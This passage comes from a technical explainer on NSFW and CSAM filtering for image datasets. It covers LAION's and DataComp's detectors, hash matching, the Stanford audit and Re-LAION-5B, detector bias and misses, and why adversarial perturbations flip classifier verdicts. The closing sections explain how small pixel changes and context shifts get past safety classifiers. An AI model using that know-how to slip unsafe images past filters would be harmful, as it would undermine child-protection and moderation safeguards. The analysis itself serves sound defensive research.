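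LAION's detector tagged 3% of LAION-5B as NSFW, while *LAION-400M* (2021), the paper on the earlier dataset, reports less than 1%. This difference is probably due more to the change of detector than to any change in the web.

### DataComp's much lower threshold

*DataComp* (2023) describes a pool of images called CommonPool, which comes from 88 billion pairs of links and texts. Of these, 16.8 billion were downloaded. Two NSFW filters removed flagged images instead of tagging them. The first uses Detoxify, a language model that rates texts for toxicity, threats, sexual content and four other problems, and discards a pair if any of the seven ratings exceeds 0.1. The second is a simpler, retrained version of LAION's head, which reached 97.4% accuracy on LAION's test set, compared with 96.1% for the original.

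The team chose the threshold for images by running the head on 40,000 random images from its pool and comparing the results with those of Google's commercial SafeSearch detector:

| Threshold | Images flagged by DataComp's head | Images flagged by Google |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 3.5% |

DataComp set the threshold at 0.1 because its head then caught nearly everything that Google's detector caught. At this threshold, the head also flags at least 10.9% of all images that Google's detector passes, counted as a share of the whole dataset, and these make up at least three quarters of the images it removes. The paper gives a false positive rate of 3.6% relative to Google, but this can't be the usual rate, the share of images passed by Google that the head flags, which would have to be above 11%. Google's detector makes mistakes too, but the head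 flags about four times as many images, which suggests that the filter discards a great many harmless pictures.

This may still be a sensible trade for a dataset builder. Schuhmann had likewise argued that false positives were acceptable under LAION-400M's dropping rule because the supply of web images is vast. CommonPool's filters, together with the removal of near-copies of test images, reduced 16.8 billion pairs to 13.1 billion, which was still more than the 12.8 billion the team wanted.

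Even this strict filter lets a lot through. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CommonPool, estimates that about 130 million of the pool's samples, or 1%, come from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as NSFW. Not every image on these sites is explicit, but the audit also found sexually explicit texts that the filter had missed. *DataComp* reports that the text filter performed poorly on innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English. About 33 million of the 130 million samples also passed a CLIP similarity check, so a good match between image and caption is not evidence that the image is safe.

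LAION's detector is still in use in 2026. According to NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, the company's toolkit downloads the detector from LAION's repository and removes images that score above 0.5 unless the user sets a different threshold. NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores before choosing one.

Suppose that the photograph of bathers gets the same score, 0.3, from both versions of the head. The four pipelines would then treat it as follows:

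| Pipeline | Test for NSFW images | Treatment of flagged images | Bathers, scoring 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | two closest categories | tag; remove on signs of a minor or an animal | depends on the categories |
| LAION-5B | p_unsafe above 0.5 | tag | kept, no tag |
| CommonPool | score above 0.1 | remove | removed |
| NVIDIA's toolkit | p_unsafe above 0.5 by default | remove | kept |

### How hash matching works

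An NSFW score cannot show that an image is illegal, because adult pornography and CSAM can both score close to 1. Hash matching, the main tool for detecting CSAM, uses two kinds of fingerprint.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or one of the SHA family, turns the bytes of a file into a short fixed-length number. MD5 produces 128 bits. Identical files always give the same number, while changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Accidental matches are therefore practically impossible. Comparing 16.2 million MD5 hashes with 5.85 billion others makes about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ pairs, and the expected number of accidental matches is

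$$\frac{9.5 \times 10^{16}}{2^{128}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-22}.$$

Exact hash matching fails when a website resizes a picture or saves it again, because the new file has an unrelated hash even though a viewer would see no difference.

A perceptual hash is computed from a picture's appearance instead of the file's bytes. A very simple version divides the picture into four areas and writes 1 for each area brighter than the overall mean and 0 for each darker area. If the areas have average brightness 200, 60, 180 and 40, the mean is 120 and the hash is 1010. If compression changes the values to 197, 63, 178 and 42, neither the mean nor the hash changes. Real systems, of which Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best known, use much more detail and accept hashes that differ slightly. An unrelated picture therefore occasionally matches, so a person with the legal authority to look has to confirm the result.

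When a dataset stores links instead of images, no one can compute a new perceptual hash for an image whose link is dead, but a cryptographic hash stored earlier is still usable. LAION had cryptographic hashes because it had computed them in early 2023 to stop anyone from slipping altered images into the dataset.

CLIP embeddings are a poor substitute for either kind of hash. *DataComp* compared CLIP with a network built to find copies, with each threshold set so that 90% of the matches were correct. The copy detector found 80% of the altered copies, and CLIP found only 2%. CLIP places different pictures of the same subject close together, so a threshold strict enough to exclude those pictures also excludes most altered copies.

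Neither kind of hash can find a new image, however obvious its content would be to a person.

### The Stanford investigation

LAION knew early on that its filter might miss some images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to eliminate links to child sexual abuse images but could not guarantee that all of them were gone. In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, a site that hosted the dataset. An engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied seven months later that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway.

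Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began a systematic search in September 2023 after an outside researcher had passed on a sample of suspicious links. As Thiel told Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), PhotoDNA found no matches in that sample, but it led the team to work out a better method. By default, the PhotoDNA service accepted about five queries per second. Checking every image in LAION-5B at that rate would have taken 37 years, so Thiel had to choose where to look:

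1. Select entries that seemed most likely to be illegal, mainly those that LAION's detector had rated most unsafe, and send their links to PhotoDNA. The service fetched the images, so the researchers neither downloaded nor saw them.
2. Pass the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may legally view such material, for confirmation.
3. Use the embeddings of confirmed images to find their nearest neighbours in the dataset. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
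4. Run a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn on images without a match, and send those with the highest scores to C3P. This step could find images that were on no list.
5. Compare the file hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The report appeared on 20 December 2023. According to 404 Media, it identified 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them. Many of the links led to mainstream platforms. Thiel suspects that much of this material was uploaded before the platforms introduced their own scanning, which usually checks a picture only at upload.

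The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about half a percent of the dataset, but probably the part where such images were most common. In his report, Thiel calls his count a significant undercount because hash lists are incomplete, NSFW classifiers make mistakes and many images had disappeared. About 30% of the links he checked were dead. He told Hendrix that the true number was at least 30% higher and, as a "gut feeling", perhaps two to five times as high.

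### The withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist and could have acted weeks earlier if Stanford had told it first. Deleting the links and republishing the rest would have been unsafe, because anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one and obtained a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had first hoped just to clean the dataset, but concluded because of this problem that it needed a much more drastic revision.

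LAION spent the first half of 2024 comparing its stored hashes with lists from C3P, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to get such images taken down, and from Thiel:

| Source of the list | Hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The two organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes in total. All but one of the matches were for image files; the exception was for the hash of a link. LAION reports 2,236 matching links, including all 1,008 that Stanford had validated. The three counts add up to 2,861, which is 625 more than LAION's total, presumably because some links appeared on more than one list.

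If so, at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links matched only Thiel's list, since the other two lists account for at most 1,147. Exact matching against 16.2 million hashes would therefore have missed nearly half of the links, either because the files differed from the listed ones or because the images weren't on the lists. Thiel's list would have missed 522 links that matched a list from C3P or the IWF.

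LAION's count of 2,236 links to potential CSAM doesn't refute estimates of many thousands, although LAION argues that it does. LAION calls the count an upper bound on the links known to its partners, but exact hashes miss every known image that someone has resized or saved again, and no list covers unknown images. Many of the links were probably dead, as child-protection organisations work to take down the images they list. But LAION's inference that about 1,228 were probably dead doesn't follow from Stanford having validated only 1,008 live ones, since Thiel examined only a small part of the dataset.

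LAION released two versions of Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. Both leave out all 2,236 links and the links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the images might reveal private information about children.

- Re-LAION-5B-research, the permissive version with the 0.95 threshold, uses a keyword list that child-protection organisations had helped to choose. It drops about 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the original dataset.
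- Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, with the 0.45 threshold, drops about 176 million pairs, or 3%.

The large removals also make the 2,236 links hard to find by comparing the old and new versions, because the comparison returns tens of millions of links. Research groups that still hold the old dataset can use the same comparison to delete the matched links from their copies without learning which ones they are.

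### Did the detector fail, or the rule?

LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches had a p_unsafe above 0.99, and that the lowest value was 0.95. If this is right, the detector classified all these images as NSFW, and removing everything above 0.5 would have eliminated them. The failure would then be the decision to tag such images instead of removing them.

Part of this conflicts with LAION's own log of the investigation, in which 92 of the samples Thiel reported had scores below 0.95. Their exact scores aren't in the log, so it's unclear how far below 0.95 they were. Thiel's claim was also weaker than LAION's. He told Hendrix that the majority of the CSAM he found had a score above 90%. *Who's in and who's out?* also notes that LAION's classifier had not tagged some of the illegal images. It is therefore safer to say "nearly all" than "all".

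High scores among the images Thiel found are also weak evidence that the detector works. Thiel started with images the detector had rated unsafe, then searched among their neighbours, which tend to have similar embeddings and so similar scores. The sample was therefore unlikely to include an illegal image that the detector had rated 0.1.

The matches with C3P's list are better evidence because LAION compared that list with the hashes of the whole dataset, regardless of score, so the search did not favour images the detector had caught. If LAION's minimum score of 0.95 applies to these matches too, as its wording suggests, the detector recognised known material very reliably. That result may not carry over to unknown images, which could be less explicit or of a different kind, and LAION has no scores for a representative sample of those.

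Timing also complicates LAION's account, because the detector that gave the high scores did not exist when LAION wrote its original rule and ran only after LAION-5B was complete. During collection, LAION apparently relied on the older comparison with categories, which had missed 8 of the 12 NSFW images in its own check. An illegal image could have stayed in the dataset because the older comparison did not recognise it as sexual, in which case the later steps probably never applied. It could also have stayed because the comparison did recognise it as sexual, but neither the text nor the closest categories indicated a minor. The published figures don't show how often each happened.

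Thiel criticised the second part of the rule. Some of the words on LAION's lists expressed legal concepts, which a model trained on captions is unlikely to associate with how a picture looks, and people who post such images don't label them in legal terms. Because the rule requires both a sexual image and a revealing text or category, it fails to flag an image when either sign is missing.

So LAION's first filter probably failed because of both its detector and its rule. Once p_unsafe was available, the detector could have removed nearly all the known cases, and they remained mainly because LAION chose to keep tagged images. Filtering by score alone would have lost 3% of the dataset, a loss LAION accepted two years later for the safer version.

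This doesn't make p_unsafe a CSAM detector. The 2,236 known links are about one in 79,000 of the 176 million images above 0.45. The score doesn't distinguish them from the rest, so a builder can use it only to discard the whole group. Re-LAION-5B-research keeps much of that group because it removes an image above 0.95 only if the text is suspicious, so an unlisted illegal image with a bland caption would still pass.

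### Combining filters with hash lists

LAION concluded that current filters alone cannot guarantee that a web-scale dataset is free of CSAM. It advises anyone who collects web images to obtain hash lists from organisations such as the IWF and C3P. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* makes a similar recommendation and also suggests PhotoDNA.

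Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed all known CSAM if it had worked with a child-protection organisation during the crawl. That is plausible only with perceptual hashing, given how many links the exact hashes missed, and even then it would cover only material the organisation knew about at the time. But the crawl is the best time to check, because the builder has every image and no links have gone dead yet. A later audit can use only the images still online and any hashes that someone saved.

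A filter with a low threshold can remove images that are on no list, but it also removes many legal ones. A hash list can catch a listed image that the filter has scored too low. Neither method catches an unlisted image that the filter wrongly scores as harmless. The lists keep growing, and Re-LAION-5B reflects them as of July 2024, so anyone who uses it today would have to run the comparison again to catch images that the organisations have identified since.

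## What detectors get wrong on ordinary images

LAION's detector matched 96.1% of the labels in LAION's own hand-labelled test. Other researchers have since tested it and competing detectors on harder images, with much worse results. Nobody had altered these images to mislead a detector, but detectors still missed nudity that took up only a small part of a scene and flagged photographs of women eating or playing sports.

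### Scores for sexual images

Qu and colleagues compared eight detectors on UnsafeBench. To build this dataset, they searched LAION-5B and Lexica, an online gallery of AI-generated pictures, for 158 keywords covering the 11 categories of OpenAI's policy. After they had labelled the results and dropped the unclear ones, 10,146 images remained, 4,048 of them unsafe. About half came from each source. They scored each detector only on the categories it is meant to cover, which for every detector except Q16 include sexual content:

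| Detector | F1, web images | F1, AI-generated images | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |

Most of these scores are less impressive than they look. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sexual category contains 683 unsafe and 371 safe images. A program that flagged every one of them would have a precision of 0.65, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.79, slightly above every detector in the table except GPT-4V. A detector with a lower F1 can still be more useful than that program, because F1 doesn't count the safe images a detector correctly passes, and heavy flagging therefore raises the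 score when most images are unsafe. The safe images are also unusually difficult, presumably because they came from searches for the same sexual keywords as the unsafe ones. UnsafeBench is therefore better for ranking detectors on hard cases than for predicting how many errors they would make in a whole web crawl.

Panchal and colleagues work for the company that makes KidsNanny, a child-safety moderation system, and they tested it against newer open detectors on the same 1,054 images. A small pixel-based classifier from FalconsAI was right about 91% of the images it flagged, but missed more than 59% of the unsafe ones. ShieldGemma 2, a VLM that Google trained for moderation, had an accuracy of 64.8% and an F1 of 0.767, which imply that it missed only 73 unsafe images but flagged 298 of the 371 safe ones. KidsNanny's own image classifier caught 89% of the unsafe images and flagged 133 safe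 ones.

Such differences are a reason to combine detectors. Aubin and colleagues filtered their dataset with three classifiers, including Falcon, apparently the FalconsAI model. They removed every image that at least one classifier flagged, 1.19 million in total. They then looked through the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known NSFW images and found nothing harmful. This is reassuring evidence about images that resemble the known ones, but weak evidence about other kinds.

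### Hate, self-harm and text

Stable Diffusion's checker, LAION's detector and NudeNet do not cover hate or self-harm, so Qu and colleagues did not score them on either. The detectors that do cover these categories performed poorly. The highest F1 for hateful images was Q16's 0.533, and the highest for self-harm was 0.590, from both GPT-4V and LLaVA.

In the hate category, GPT-4V's F1 score was only 0.423, lower than Q16's, because it flagged 42.5% of the safe images, compared with Q16's 17%. But it missed 14% of the hateful images, while Q16 missed 31%. A platform that has people review flagged images might well prefer GPT-4V. Running both would still miss 58 hateful images, some of which contained neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

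Researchers often pair Q16 with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either flags it. The pair covers most of the categories, but its F1 across them was only 0.665. With a VLM, results also depend on how the question is worded. GPT-4V's F1 across all categories was 0.61 when the prompt left "unsafe" undefined, and 0.68 and 0.71 with the two prompts that defined it.

Any fixed list of categories omits some harms. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected AI-generated images that participants in the Global South had identified as harmful, and ran ShieldGemma 2 on them. The model rated 55.5% of the images safe in all three of its categories (violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content). Some of these images probably showed harms outside those categories, but the model may have missed others that fell within them.

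Words written on a harmless picture can also make it unsafe. Panchal and colleagues found 44 images in the sexual category whose label depended mainly on text, 25 of them unsafe. ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 of the 25, but its precision was 60%, hardly better than the 57% from flagging all 44. LlavaGuard, another VLM trained for moderation, caught 14. KidsNanny, which extracts the text and passes it to a language model, caught all 25 with eight false positives. The sample is small, but it suggests that reading the text separately helps.

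### AI-generated images

Stable Diffusion's checker is meant for generated images, but its F1 for sexual content fell from 0.833 on web images to 0.727 on AI-generated ones. LAION's detector and NudeNet, both trained on web images, also did worse on generated images, while MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, did better on them. This suggests that detectors work best on the kind of images used to build them. *InGuard* (2026) raises the same concern about applying detectors for natural images to generated ones. But the web and AI-generated halves of UnsafeBench contain different pictures, so the generated ones may be harder to classify.

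Qu and colleagues looked for a more specific cause by grouping the misclassified images by their CLIP embeddings. An artistic style and a grid layout of several small pictures were both common among the generated images. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took 40 unsafe web photographs that the detectors had classified correctly and made painted versions of each at six strengths and grid versions in three sizes. They discarded cases where the editing had changed the content, which left 17 originals with 153 variations. LAION's detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally made more errors as the style became stronger and the grid finer.

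The detectors had classified all the originals correctly, so their accuracy could not improve. The further decline with stronger changes is better evidence that style and layout matter, though 17 photographs are too few to show how much. Whether nudity in a painting is unsafe is also debatable. Qu and colleagues judged images by content regardless of style, but an art website would probably count many of these "misses" as correct.

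Training on generated images helps, but a head trained on embeddings may not transfer well to other datasets. The 11 heads that Qu and colleagues trained on UnsafeBench reached an F1 of 0.859 on held-out images from the same dataset, compared with 0.844 for their retrained LLaVA. On five outside datasets, the heads averaged 0.752, while LLaVA averaged 0.836 and GPT-4V 0.830.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, compared three detectors with human judgement on 400 images from recent generators. Two annotators labelled the images independently, with a kappa of 0.786, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The detectors matched the final labels at very different rates:

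| Detector | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 89.2% |
| MultiHeaded (listed as "Unsafe Diffusion") | 73.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 59.0% |

The checker scored 59.0% partly because it looks only for sexual content, while Leng and colleagues also counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as unsafe. The score is therefore a fair measure of how well the checker works as a general safety filter, but not of how well it detects nudity.

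### Dilution

A small unsafe part of a crowded picture may contribute very little to the embedding, an effect that Rando and colleagues call dilution. In one of their tests, Stable Diffusion's checker missed explicit content about half the time when it was only one element of a larger scene.

A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose that the parts of an image, encoded separately, would have the embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_n$, all of length 1, and that the encoder adds them with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. Suppose also that the parts are unrelated, so that their embeddings are at right angles, and that only $u_1$ has any similarity to the unsafe concept $c$. Then

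$$\cos(\phi(x), c) = \frac{w_1}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}}\ \cos(u_1, c).$$

If the unsafe part alone has a similarity of 0.27 to the concept, a checker with a threshold of 0.19 flags it. Adding one equally prominent object lowers the similarity to $0.27/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.191$, just above the threshold. Adding two lowers it to $0.27/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.156$, and the image passes, although the unsafe part has not changed.

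Real embeddings don't add up this neatly, but *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar sum for an idealised version of CLIP. In this version, the embedding of a two-object image must be as close as possible to the embeddings of both objects and far from those of all others. Under the paper's assumptions, the image's embedding has to be a combination of the two single-object embeddings. Dilution would then result from representing a scene by one vector and comparing it by cosine similarity, and better training of the same design would not remove it.

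A trained head has an advantage over the checker because it can learn to pick up a weak signal instead of comparing the whole embedding with a word. The signal is still harder to detect in crowded scenes. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), simple classifiers were trained to identify the properties of individual objects from CLIP's image embeddings, and their accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many. NSFW detection is probably less affected, since a head only has to recognise that something unsafe is present, not which object has which property.

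*DetailCLIP* (2022) found that CLIP searches became steadily less accurate as the largest object took up less of the image. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that CLIP encodes the most prominent object first and treats the others largely as its context.

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of position using photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. CLIP had to choose among four descriptions, only one of which correctly named both the object and the furniture. ViT-L/14, the model that most embedding-based detectors use, chose correctly for 94.2% of the photographs when the object was on the furniture, near the centre of the picture, and for 76.7% when it was beside or under the furniture. The smaller ViT-B/32 chose correctly for 62.9% and 31.9%,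 respectively. Chew and colleagues found the same kind of gap in artificial images where the object's size stayed constant, so size alone does not explain it.

They traced the loss to the last step of encoding. CLIP's image encoder divides the picture into patches, computes a vector for each and combines these into one final vector. The patch vectors still contained information about objects near the edge, but the final vector drew mainly on the centre. Drawing red boxes around the objects reduced the problem for some models. For ViT-L/14, it left accuracy on off-centre objects unchanged and lowered accuracy on central ones.

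Standard preprocessing can also discard part of an image before encoding begins. It scales the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps the central square, so a 3:2 photograph loses a third of its longer side. Checking sections of the image separately, as Rando and colleagues suggested, could address both cropping and dilution, but each section needs its own pass through the encoder. With five sections per image, LAION would have spent five weeks computing its embeddings instead of one.

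### Context shifts

In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related failure they call a context shift, where changing the harmless parts of a scene causes a detector to miss the unsafe part. They generated 36,000 NSFW images with varied content and surroundings, and tested classifiers including the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini. The classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The same kind of failure occurred in commercial image and video generators.

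These rates don't apply directly to everyday uploads, because all the images were synthetic and the collection was designed to vary the context. But they show that replacing an embedding-based detector with a VLM does not remove the problem. VLMs generally work from many vectors per image, so the dilution of a single vector cannot fully explain their misses. They may also give too much weight to a scene's overall appearance.

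### False positives on women, food and a president

Leu and colleagues measured false positives. They ran three detectors on photographs of people that they treated as safe, so every flagged image counted as an error. About 11,100 photographs came from Google's Conceptual Captions, a web collection, and 11,628 came from MS-COCO. Both sets had labels for the perceived gender and skin tone of the people shown, and Conceptual Captions also had labels for age. Another 11,685 photographs without people served as a control. They set LAION's detector to a threshold of 0.7.

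| Detector | Control images flagged | Web: women | Web: men | MS-COCO: women | MS-COCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 1 | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 131 | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Pixel-based network | 10 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's detector made almost no errors on pictures without people, but in the web collection it flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men. Some of those flags may be correct by LAION's standard, which counts suggestive pictures as NSFW, and Leu and colleagues acknowledge that the web collection may contain more borderline images. MS-COCO is a fairer test because it mostly shows everyday scenes. The detector still flagged pictures of women there more than six times as often. Women appeared in 31% of the MS-COCO photographs but in 185 of the 249 that the detector flagged. If used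 to filter a dataset, it would remove harmless pictures of women far more often than harmless pictures of men.

To find out which parts of a picture raised the score, Leu and colleagues covered random regions and measured how the output changed. For LAION's detector, the face mattered most in almost every flagged image. In one photograph, a woman's face mattered most, although the man beside her showed much more skin. Exposed skin seemed to matter too, but less. A plausible explanation is that women's faces are common in the pornography the detector learned from, so it treats them as evidence of pornography.

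All three detectors flagged people with lighter skin more often. On the web collection, LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of images showing lighter skin and 1.9% of those showing darker skin. The darker-skin rate is based on only 1,048 images, and Leu and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. Rates also varied with age. LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of the images of people aged 15 to 29, 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64 and none of the 223 images of older people. Stable Diffusion's checker had its highest rate, 9.1%, on harmless pictures of children under 15, perhaps partly because of its special-care rule for children.

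The checker's other errors fit its reliance on similarity to a few words. It flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, apparently because of their shapes, while the other two detectors flagged none of the food-only pictures. Rando and colleagues also generated non-explicit pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP had placed the pictures of Trump close to one of the unsafe concepts, and the checker's developers could hardly have predicted this unintended association from their list of words.

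The audit measured false positives but not false negatives, because Leu and colleagues lacked a reliable set of NSFW images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. We therefore can't tell from their results which of the three detectors is best overall. The pixel-based network flagged the fewest people, but a detector can also flag few people because it misses many NSFW images.

### Images that differ in one detail

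In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to the detail that makes an image unsafe or to its general appearance. They started with images that violated a written policy and used an image editor to change only the offending detail, such as a weapon or blood. GPT-4o then checked whether each edit had changed that detail and nothing else, and rejected 72% of the edits. Human reviewers rejected 23% of the remainder. This left 1,510 pairs, each with an unsafe image and a nearly identical safe one.

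Eight VLMs were given each image together with the policy that applied to it. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The best model, a small version of Google's Gemma 3, was right 73.0% of the time, GPT-4o 63.1%, and the worst model 57.9%. GPT-4o recognised only 39% of the unsafe images. The most common error was to label both images in a pair safe. Larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family, mainly because they flagged fewer images. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

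The close resemblance between the images explains only some of the errors. The models were only 0.2 to 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary, unpaired images from the same source, so they had trouble applying the policies even without closely matched pairs. But LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, did make more errors on pairs whose images had more similar CLIP embeddings.

Such pairs are probably even harder for a detector that works only from the embedding, but CLIP's embeddings keep some of the detail that distinguishes safe images from unsafe ones. Helbling and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of CLIP and other encoders, with 2 to 32 examples per class. Adding edited, safe versions of the unsafe training images improved the classifiers' results on new images, probably because it helped them learn which small differences in the embedding should change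 the classification.

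## Why a small perturbation can change the verdict

The errors described so far were unintentional, but an attacker can also cause errors deliberately by changing many pixels so slightly that a person still sees the same picture. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, so a detector that is robust to noise can still fail under attack.

An adversarial perturbation is the most damaging change within a fixed budget. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and a detector $f$, it is the $\delta$ that achieves

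$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the verdict is wrong. The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value move by 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add the condition that a person would still classify the altered image correctly. For a large network, researchers can only approximate the maximum, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists.

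### Many small changes that add up

The standard starting point is an argument from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let $s(x)$ be the detector's score and $g_i$ its gradient for input $i$, meaning the rate at which the score changes when that one pixel value changes. For small perturbations,

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i .$$

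No term in the sum can be larger than $\varepsilon|g_i|$. It reaches that size when $\delta_i$ uses the whole budget and has the same sign as $g_i$. The largest possible increase is therefore

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i| ,$$

and reversing all the signs gives an equally large decrease.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 inputs. Assume that each has a gradient of only 0.0001, in one direction or the other, so that changing a single pixel value by 8/255 moves the score by about 0.000003. If all the changes work together, they move the score by

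$$\frac{8}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.47 .$$

With random signs, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0012 .$$

| Inputs | Worst case | Typical random change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.0003 | 100 |
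| 150,528 | 0.47 | 0.0012 | 388 |

An image with a p_unsafe of 0.80 would still score about 0.80 after random noise, but the worst perturbation would lower it to 0.33, below LAION's threshold of 0.5. Real detectors show the same contrast. Qu and colleagues found that LAION's detector kept nearly all its correct verdicts under random noise but almost none under the strongest attack with the same perturbation budget.

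A score close to 1 offers less protection than it seems to, because the sigmoid at the end of LAION's head turns large differences in the head's last sum, $t$, into small differences in the score. A p_unsafe of 0.99 corresponds to $t \approx 4.6$. If the gradient of $t$ were 0.001 per input, the worst perturbation would lower $t$ by 4.7, which would reduce the score to about 0.47.

Whether the verdict changes therefore depends on how far the score is from the threshold and how large the gradients are. Qu and colleagues found that AI-generated images differed from web images in both respects. Detectors tended to be less confident about generated images, which puts their scores nearer the threshold, and the same perturbation budget tended to raise the loss more. This may be why most of the detectors were easier to attack on generated images.

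The formula is exact for a linear classifier, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on one that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on perturbed ones. The budget was large, a quarter of the pixel range, but people could still read the digits because they were almost pure black and white. The researchers also trained neural networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. Random noise almost never comes close to the worst perturbation, so training on it did little to make the networks resistant.

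### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why training makes a detector sensitive to so many of them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace this sensitivity to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

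$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0 .$$

It is robust if it is still useful after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict an image's label, but a small perturbation to the image can make that feature misleading. Ordinary training rewards only predictive usefulness, so a network will learn a faint texture as readily as the shape of a body if both help it predict the label.

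A pattern can be a reliable clue and still be easy to reverse. Suppose that unsafe images contain a faint pattern of light and dark that shifts each pixel value by 0.01, and that safe images contain its negative. If other content makes each value vary by about 0.2, nobody could see the pattern, and no single pixel would reveal it. But a network that averages the evidence from all 150,528 values reduces the variation to about 0.0005, which makes the pattern about 19 times as large as the remaining variation. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so the pattern would stand out less.) An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can shift every value by three times the strength of the pattern and turn the evidence for "unsafe" into stronger evidence for "safe".

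Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then gave it that class as its label. To a person, nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels:

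| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% |
| Random new class | 63.3% |
| New class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% |
| Guessing | 10% |

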